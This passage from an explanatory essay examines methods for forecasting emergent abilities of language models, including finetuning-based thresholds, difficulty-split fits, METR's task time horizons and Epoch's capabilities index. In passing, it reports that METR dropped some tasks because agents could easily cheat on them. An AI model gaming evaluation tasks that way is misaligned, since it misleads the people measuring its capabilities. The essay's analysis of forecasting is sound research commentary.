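These were held-out tests, since the larger models already existed and the true thresholds were observable. Snell and colleagues also compared versions of the method on the same four benchmarks and found, for example, that a power law in D forecast less accurately than one in log D. The reported errors therefore come from a formula that had already done well on these benchmarks, and they may be smaller than its errors on a new benchmark would be.

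A separate test used a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different data. From the 3-billion-parameter models, the method correctly predicted that the second version would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss, and so earlier, than the first.

### A forecast that nobody could check

Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems at the first attempt, and the 70-billion model solved 0.16%. After finetuning all three, they forecast that performance would begin to rise at a loss 0.15 nats below the largest model's. Under their scaling law for Llama 2, this corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 250 to 500 billion.

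This was a forecast of a result that did not exist, but checking it would require a larger model trained on Llama 2's data. Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter version can't be used as the test because it was trained on different data, and the comparison between the two OpenLLaMA versions shows that changing the data changes the threshold.

The method also depends on pretraining loss reliably predicting skill. OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored similarly at equal loss, both before and after finetuning. Xu and colleagues found exceptions in their own models. On C-Eval, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same loss, and on GSM8K the score at a given loss depended on the learning rate schedule.

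Berti and colleagues describe a more striking exception from Elhady and others, who continued training Llama 2 on Basque text, with and without some English mixed in. Both versions ended with almost the same loss on Basque text, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions jumped by eight points in the version with English and never rose sharply in the other. A forecast based only on the Basque loss would have been nearly the same for both.

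Even where the method works, it extrapolates to only about four times the compute. OpenAI extrapolated a thousandfold for GPT-4, but started from problems the small models could sometimes solve.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can hide changes in the scores that make it up. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 public models on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, using a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability given to the listed options. They then sorted the questions by how well the pre-jump models had done on them.

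Scores on the hardest questions first fell as compute grew and then rose. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. Over the middle range of compute, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average score stayed flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising again.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction, which a model must be able to detect before it can learn to ignore it. For example, one MMLU question asks which way heat *doesn't* flow without external energy. Smaller models tended to miss the word "doesn't" and gave the right answer the lowest probability of the four. For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which larger networks first overfit their training data and then generalise better as they grow further.

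Some of the pattern may come from the sorting itself. When asked which product is made from cacao seeds, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b gave chocolate probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. Pythia-160m may have learned the answer when Pythia-1b had not, or it may have made a confident guess that happened to be right. If models of similar size tend to guess alike, sorting questions by their scores puts the lucky guesses in the easy group and the unlucky ones in the hard group. Scores in both groups would then move back towards the average once larger models guessed differently.

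The same sorting did not produce the pattern on three tasks where scores improve steadily, which is some evidence against this explanation. But models guess less on such tasks, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out. The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo measured the probability of the right option among everything the model could write, the dips disappeared from the arithmetic and Persian tasks.

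The forecasting method Slice-and-Sandwich divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and leaves out the middle one. It fits one polynomial to the scores on the easy questions and another to those on the hard questions, using only models from before the jump. It extends both curves, averages them, and converts the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to data from the same models.

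On MMLU, the forecast rose after the threshold, as the actual scores did, while the usual S-curve fitted to overall accuracy missed the rise. On arithmetic, the S-curve also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. The method also predicted a rise on an analogies task where average accuracy had been falling slightly, although it overestimated the rise.

These successes depend heavily on hindsight. Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye on the complete accuracy curve, then used it both to choose the models for the fit and to sort the questions. They also chose the polynomials to suit the pattern. A parabola that has fallen and begun to level off must eventually rise, so fitting one to the hard questions ensures that the forecast recovers. For the easy questions they used a fifth-degree polynomial, and they explain that they chose odd and even degrees because they had observed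 both groups improving after the threshold, which a forecaster with only the models below the threshold could not have seen.

Other choices of degree or cutoff often gave poor forecasts. Seventh-degree curves failed for the easy questions, and fourth- and sixth-degree curves failed for the hard ones. Lowering the MMLU compute cutoff somewhat made the fifth-degree forecast fail too. Berti and colleagues warn that relying on retrospective data may limit the method's power on new tasks. A fair test would fix the degrees and the grouping rule now and apply them to a benchmark where every current model scores near chance.

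Xu and colleagues also divide questions by difficulty, but they avoid forecasting the flat ones directly. They generated 100 answers to every question from each of a series of small models, and grouped questions whose success rates changed with size in a similar way. For each group they fitted

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a / C^b − c)

where C is compute, g is the chance level, and c allows for a ceiling below 100%. Similar questions have similar losses, which reduces the error from converting an average loss into an average success rate.

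They then set aside the groups that showed no reliable rise, forecast performance on the rest, and used a smooth curve to convert that forecast into a score for the whole benchmark. They kept the large model's answers out of the grouping. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55%, much better than most earlier results. But the method assumes that questions still at the floor will keep their usual relationship to those already improving. If every question that tests a new ability is still at the floor, there is no improving group to start from.

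### Warning signs inside a single training run

All these methods treat the point at which an ability emerges as a property of a model's size or loss, but it also depends on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia models trained from ten random seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten models learned to at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing still varied between seeds. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, success also varied between seeds.

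Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict from the model's internals when each run would gain the ability, which was again continuing repeated sequences. This ability relies on a component that forms earlier and attends to the previous token. Howe measured when this component appeared in 30 small networks that differed only in their seeds. The ability followed about 975 training steps later, and the runs in which the component formed first were almost always the first to gain the ability. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

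Howe then fixed the rule, with an interval of 150 steps either way, and registered it before training new networks. The forecast interval contained the outcome in all ten runs of a wider network and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. All of these models were very small.

Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten networks that could not gain the ability. The component still formed in all ten, so the rule raised ten false alarms. Also requiring an early sign of the copying behaviour eliminated these false alarms.

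Changing the learning rate or batch size altered the 975-step gap between the warning sign and the ability by a factor of about 2.3. In 80 completed runs, Howe found that the ratio was steadier than the gap, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the warning sign appeared. This was a post-hoc rescaling of the time axis, but Howe then registered the new rule and tested it on five runs at a new learning rate, and all five outcomes fell inside its predicted interval. The warning sign still appeared only after about 84% of the steps leading to the ability, and the method requires knowing beforehand which internal component the ability depends on.

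## Task time horizons and capability indices as constructed scales

Howe found a rule in finished training runs, registered it, and then tested it on new ones. The best-known chart of AI progress has a similar history. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a measure called the time horizon, partly with past models in mind. METR found that the measure had grown exponentially and published the trend before the release of the models that would test it. Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index from dozens of benchmarks. Analysts built this scale from past results too, and now use it to make forecasts.

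### From human working time to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code takes about 8 hours.

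The researchers first measured how long the tasks take people. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

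p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These two values imply that β is about 1, so doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The curve gives about a 20% chance of success on a four-hour task.

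A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours or that it solves every two-hour task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 11 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249). They extended the line to predict when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours), which gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

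The straight line is a real finding because the method doesn't guarantee it. The units come from how long people take to do the tasks, and calculating a horizon doesn't involve release dates. But the horizontal axis is calendar time, so extending the line also means predicting what developers will decide to build, as in Steinhardt's contest.

### Choices made with the data in view

The first version of the trend used no task shorter than a minute and only nine models, from 2023 and 2024. The estimated doubling time of the horizon was about six months with all nine models, but about three months with only the 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues thought the trend was too unstable to extrapolate, so they wrote 66 very short tasks, which let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the line back to 2019.

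This amounts to a held-out test run backwards in time. The models since 2023, without the short tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. Researchers wrote the short tasks before seeing any model attempt them, which removes one way to influence the result. But they aimed for lengths of 2 to 15 seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were already known to be weak. Success rates also jump at the boundary between the short tasks and the longer ones, so the early part of the trend line depends on how comparable the two sets of tasks are.

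They chose the exponential after comparing it with a linear and a hyperbolic curve, both of which fitted badly. They reasoned that with 11 models, a formula with more parameters would probably overfit. They also tried other task weightings, other ways of timing people, and partial credit instead of pass or fail, and say that these checks informed their choice of method. Most of the checks concern the slope, which changed little. For example, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, though it was only about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

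The slope matters more than the level for a long forecast. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving all horizons would move the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would move it by 4.8 years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend and adds the uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could be wrong if the people timed on harder tasks were more skilled, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

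The forecast also depends on the period used to fit the trend. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models alone, about half the headline figure, and said they had much less confidence in the recent trend. A reader in March 2025 could therefore extrapolate from at least two trend lines, which diverge quickly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) later put the figure for 2024 at about 185 days.

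### The models of 2025

The table compares both lines' forecasts with the results for models that set a new record on the original tasks between April and November 2025. Each forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon. All values are in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets. The last column comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a revised set of tasks.

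| Model and release | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 104 days | Measured, original tasks | Measured, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 70 | 83 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4, July | 92 | 145 | 109 (48–235) | |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August | 100 | 174 | 114 (56–215) | |
| GPT-5, August | 101 | 176 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | 142 | 352 | 173 (81–411) | |
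| Claude Opus 4.5, November | 144 | 364 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the original tasks, the two lines predicted about equally well. The slow line was too low for all six models, typically by a factor of 1.4, and the fast line was too high for five of them, typically by a factor of 1.5. Their skill scores, calculated on the logarithm of the horizon relative to a forecast of no change, were 0.86 and 0.84. Progress was clearly exponential or close to it, but its rate cannot be determined from these nine months of data.

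All twelve forecasts fall inside the measured intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this only weakly supports either line. Much of the width comes from uncertainty that affects all the models together. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, including the 59 minutes from which the forecasts start.

Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet also makes the slow line look better, because that model was above the fitted trend. Kwa and colleagues' central date of late 2029 for a one-month horizon implies that the trend was at roughly 30 to 40 minutes in February 2025. Slow forecasts starting from that value would have been even lower.

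### What the new tasks did to the old values

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or changed tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. The new tasks came from an existing collection and had since passed METR's quality checks.

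The revision was made for good reasons unrelated to the trend, but it lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks and 59 times on the revised tasks, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

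The revision also changed how the forecasts scored. On the revised tasks, the slow line falls below the measured interval for all three remeasured models in the table, and the fast line falls inside it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed, so the starting point doesn't explain the difference. Someone scoring the March 2025 trend would have called it somewhat low in December but wrong in February.

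The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early part of the trend line is still fitted to their old values.

The time horizon is therefore not a fixed metric across the revision. METR attributes the changed trend to "updating our pool of tasks without having a rigid selection criteria". Within each version the tasks stay largely the same, so the 2025 results on the original tasks are the fairest test of the March forecast. Even in that test, METR chooses each model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools and manages its steps), and people decide whether a suspicious success counts. METR tunes the scaffold on separate practice tasks, which limits the scope for hindsight but doesn't remove it.

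In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. A forecast of the horizon therefore has to specify the version of the analysis code as well as the tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The slow line predicted about 3 hours for that date and the fast line about 10. The measured value was 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), four times the slow forecast. Even the shortest doubling time in the headline interval, 171 days, gives only 4 hours.

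*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a registered forecast that this result overtook. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had published her expectations for 2026 on 14 January. She thought the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 because recent progress looked faster, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was far too low. She had expected agents to fail about half of 24-hour tasks in December, but she notes in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post that Opus 4.6 already solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

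Cotra's estimate of "less than 20 hours" also shows how a trend can seem to hold despite its errors. She applied the old doubling time starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same doubling time gives only 9 hours for the end of 2026. Each time a forecaster restarts the line at the newest point, the chart no longer shows the earlier error, and only the slope can still be refuted.

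METR's *February 2026 progress report* calls the revised task suite "nearly saturated", and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon. This upper limit on what the tasks can measure makes a forecast of a 40-hour horizon almost as hard to check as a forecast of a 0.01% success rate, where a lower limit on measurement hides early progress.

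On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

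GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. For the start of that month, the slow line from March 2025 gives 6 hours and the fast line gives 40, almost exactly a working week. The fast line's success is a reason to register a doubling time of about 105 days now and test it on the new tasks. It does not show that the line was right all along, because Kwa and colleagues trusted it less than the slow line, its value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about twice too high, and the tasks have changed twice since they drew it. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of ten times a year.

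Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do at least half of all tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so the exponential trend in horizons would have to become faster than exponential before anyone built one.

### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

The chart treats each doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log time in METR's formula with a flexible increasing curve f, shared by all the systems:

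log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

The value α is a system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It came out close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

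In Kwa and colleagues' data, the models from late 2023 to late 2024 mostly lie in the flat range, from 8.6 minutes for a version of GPT-4 to 29 minutes for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that year's fast growth may therefore be a small gain in ability that the scale exaggerated.

Nguyen and Fithian chose their curve after seeing the results, as in any other rescaling, but they tested it more rigorously than by checking whether a chart looked straight. They repeatedly held out some of the data, and their curves predicted the successes and failures in it better than METR's did. This supports the new scale for tasks and systems like the existing ones, but it doesn't test forecasts of future models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

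Another critique, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, uses human performance as the reference and defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which people start to do better than the agent. METR's human testers also failed more often on longer tasks. Under METR's method, their 50% horizon would be about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because the pay encouraged people to give up early. The alternative definition is a poor basis for a trend because when the human and agent success curves fall at almost the same rate, the point where they cross can be almost anywhere.

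### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Most objections concern the tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program can score all of them, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. If developers train models on tasks like those in the scale, time horizons will grow faster than general ability.

Kwa and colleagues had looked for such a gap by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but success rates improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. However, the tasks covered a limited range of messiness. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

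METR replies to critics that it never meant the horizon to cover all work. It compares the testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project. In a small check on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. METR expects horizons in different fields to span several orders of magnitude, but says it found similar exponential growth in other fields.

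Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work does not lag behind the trend by a constant factor. If it did, the trend would still be useful. At 80% success, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half at the current pace. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, which would make the delay longer every month. Four months is a short period for judging a slope, as the 2024 models showed.

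METR's November update includes some tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The straight-line trend is therefore a forecast about well-specified software tasks, and its success is not evidence about research judgement.

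### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no outside anchor like human time. Epoch AI fits it to results on 41 benchmarks, few of which have results for every model. The fit uses the S-shaped curve from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The fit jointly estimates each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D and slope α. If the first and second models were tested on one benchmark, and the second and third on another, the overlap puts all three on one scale. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, even after the older benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models.

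The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, because predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every C and D, or double every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. A 20-point increase therefore represents as much progress as there was between those two models, but percentage increases are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary.

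The S-curve is also an assumption. Stretching the upper part of the capability scale would bend a straight trend, and a different S-shaped formula could fit the same benchmark scores on the stretched scale. The analyst has less freedom here than with a single curve, because one scale has to fit all 41 benchmarks.

Past index values can also change, because Epoch AI periodically adds results and refits the index. If an old model does surprisingly well on a new benchmark, its C will rise. An analyst who "predicts" 2025 from today's index values for 2024 is therefore using values that later results have already influenced. A proper backtest would have to refit the index at each past date with only the results available then. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes simple forecasts of future capability and tries to detect sudden accelerations, but according to Epoch AI's summary of the paper,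 its method assumes a single break, and real accelerations may be more gradual. The published backtest closest in method is by Pimpale and colleagues, whose best forecasts also used a single score derived from several benchmarks as an intermediate step.

Even a perfect forecast of the index gives a benchmark score only if someone already knows that benchmark's difficulty and slope. In this invented example, capability rises in a straight line and three benchmarks respond very differently:

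| ECI | Difficulty 150, slope 0.2 | Difficulty 165, slope 0.4 | Difficulty 180, slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 150 | 50% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% | 12% |

The two harder benchmarks have the same score at an index value of 150, and an ordinary test would record zero for both. At 170, one is at 88% and the other at 12%. A straight line on the index is therefore compatible with a sudden jump on a benchmark, and it can't be used to predict when the jump will happen while every model still scores near zero. The index is more useful once scores have started to rise. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 with 8% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and GPT-5 mini at 142.0 with 19%.

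A single number also can't represent a model's separate strengths, which is why Ruan and colleagues used three. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. To capture such differences, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the index with four abilities per model, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Adding abilities never worsens the fit to past scores, so only new scores can show whether it improves forecasts.

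ECI is least informative about work unlike its benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

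## What a successful forecast would show about emergent abilities

Suppose that someone forecasts a jump on a benchmark from models that still score near chance, and the next model's score matches the forecast. Many people would conclude that the ability was never emergent. Their argument has three steps:

1. An ability is emergent only if nobody can predict from smaller models how its score will rise under a fixed metric.
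2. A stated method predicted the rise from smaller models.
3. So the ability was not emergent.

The conclusion follows from the premises. One participant in the LessWrong thread on the "mirage" paper by Schaeffer and colleagues assumes the first premise, calling unpredictability the central claim about emergent abilities.

The premise that no method could have predicted an emergent ability is stronger than the 2022 definition it comes from, which requires only that simple extrapolation from smaller models fail. A forecaster who finetunes the small models, or measures the probabilities they give to correct answers, is doing more than simple extrapolation. The small models' scores are still flat, and extending them would still give the wrong prediction, so the ability remains emergent in the 2022 sense even after a perfect forecast. The forecast refutes only the stronger premise, though that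 is the one that matters to anyone who wants advance warning.

### Predictable from what, and how far ahead

Even the claim that no method could forecast an ability is incomplete unless it specifies the smaller models, their training data, the task, the extrapolation distance and how close a forecast must come. Wei concedes part of this in his 2023 reply to critics. He says a model with one or two parameters would perform at random on most tasks, so almost every ability is unpredictable from small enough models, and he mentions the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion to name a particular size. He also says that some results are predictable from models with less than a thousandth of the larger model's compute, while others are unpredictable even from models with half of it.

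If a method predicts a score to within 5 points from models with a thousandth of the target's compute, the ability is predictable at a distance of 1,000 for that task and training recipe. It is also predictable at shorter distances in the same series, because a forecaster with larger models could still use the small ones. The forecast wouldn't show that the ability is predictable at a distance of 10,000. It also wouldn't show that the ability is predictable with different training data, since Snell and colleagues found that new data can move the threshold.

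Forecasting methods also change. An ability that nobody could have forecast in 2022 might be easy to forecast with the methods of 2026, even though the models are the same. Similarly, in 1871 Mendeleev used the periodic table to predict several properties of germanium, which nobody isolated until 1886. Before the periodic table, nobody had a basis for that prediction. Unpredictability therefore depends partly on what forecasters know. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review by a physicist, accordingly lists it among the subjective characteristics of emergent phenomena and discontinuity among the objective ones.

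### A jump that someone saw coming

Another comparison in the LessWrong thread separates suddenness from unpredictability. In both of its scenarios, language models suddenly learn to hack into computers competently, but in one this happens at 10²⁸ FLOP and in the other at a level of compute that nobody can predict. The participant who proposed the comparison finds both worrying, but the unpredictable one much more so.

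Knowing the threshold in advance gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't make the ability arrive any less suddenly. Suppose the largest model so far used a tenth of the threshold compute, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year. The threshold is then about 20 months away, or between 10 and 29 months if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. That is enough time to plan defences, but a developer who goes from half the threshold to twice the threshold in one step will still see the ability appear all at once.

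The hurdle example from Windows on Theory works the same way. Suppose an athlete's average jump rises by 1 cm a week, and individual jumps vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

| Average jump | 80 cm | 90 cm | 95 cm | 100 cm | 105 cm | 110 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearing 1 metre | 0.003% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

When the athlete's jumps average 80 cm, a coach can predict that in 20 weeks the athlete will have an even chance of clearing the hurdle. Even if the coach is right, the success rate stays near zero throughout the earlier training and then rises from 2% to 98% in the 20 weeks around that date. Anyone arguing that progress was gradual has to point to the height of the jumps instead, which is a separate argument about the metric.

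Some changes look sudden even under a continuous metric. In the Pythia models examined in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which were up to 1,000 training steps apart. The researchers copied attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the network draws on, from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Copying them in up to 16 parts of the network recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, though the change could have been gradual within those 1,000 steps.

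Howe forecast the timing of a closely related ability, and his registered intervals contained 24 of 25 outcomes. In those small networks the ability was both abrupt and predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues require an emergent ability to be sharp and unpredictable, so this one doesn't qualify, but its abruptness wasn't an artifact of the metric.

### Definitions that do not depend on prediction

Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If L is the loss and η is the threshold, performance above chance is

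performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. They add that nobody can predict such abilities merely by extending the trend from models with higher loss, but this is not part of the definition. A correct forecast therefore leaves the ability just as emergent as before.

Their formula can even be used to make forecasts. Combined with the usual power law for loss, it gives the model size N at which the ability should appear:

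N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the floor, and N₀ and α are constants. With invented values of 1.7 for the floor and 0.3 for α, a threshold of 2.2 gives a model size of 10 × N₀, and a threshold of 2.1 gives 21 × N₀. An error of 0.1 in the threshold would therefore change the predicted model size by about a factor of two.

It is hard to find the threshold before any model has crossed it. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The threshold became visible only in longer runs, where all four tasks began to improve at a loss of about 2.2. This agreement would be stronger evidence that the next hard exam has the same threshold if the four tasks were unrelated, but one is a translation of another, and MMLU and C-Eval are both collections of exam questions.

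Once one model has gained an ability, a forecaster can use the loss at which it did so to predict when a second model will gain it, but this method can't predict when the first model will. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested this idea on the abilities to recall and continue sequences from earlier in the prompt. Models of different sizes gained these abilities at closely matching losses, except that the smallest gained one of them at a loss about 0.02 higher.

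Du and colleagues also warn that losses are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers or training data. The figure of 2.2 applies to their mixture of English and Chinese text. They also say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

Under other definitions, a successful forecast has no bearing on whether an ability is emergent. McKenzie calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts don't, and says that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for that. No single artificial neuron can translate a sentence, so by this definition translation is emergent even in the smallest network that can do it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* attributes emergence to the cooperative, nonlinear behaviour of a network's components, and argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds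 miss this. These are reasonable uses of the word, but they make nearly everything a language model does emergent, so they can't help a developer predict which model will have which ability.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

Wei lists four features that make emergence notable, and unpredictability is only the first. The others are that developers do not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, that nobody knows their full range because nobody has tested every possible task, and that further scaling will probably produce more of them. A successful forecast covers one named task with a fixed metric, so even twenty correct forecasts would not show what else the model can do.

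Wei gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This lowers the scores of small models and greatly raises those of large ones. A fixed metric includes the prompt, so a forecaster could predict a model's score on direct answers exactly and still miss how much better it would do when asked to reason first.

The LessWrong thread also quotes an imaginary dialogue by the writer Gwern, in which a forecaster who has extended the loss curve is asked at what loss a model could hack computers, which ability will come next and how much money the next improvement will earn. The forecaster can only reply that the line keeps going down. Gwern suspects that the smooth loss curve is the average of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped ones. If a model could learn 1,000 skills and each lowered the loss by the same amount, the loss would be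 the same whichever 300 it had learned. Windows on Theory similarly argues that someone who can predict the loss of a model trained with N FLOP may still not know which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can solve.

There is some evidence that the order in which tasks emerge is predictable, at least among known tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded this order during the training of several models. With a score of 0.5 as the threshold for having learned a task, the average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. The lowest correlation among the 36 pairs was 0.60.

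However, when a task counted as learned at half of the model's own best score, the average fell to 0.53 and the lowest value to 0.09. A forecaster has to fix the rule for counting a task as learned in advance, because the choice of rule can determine whether the order looks predictable. Such a list is also limited to tasks that someone has already written.

### When the random seed decides

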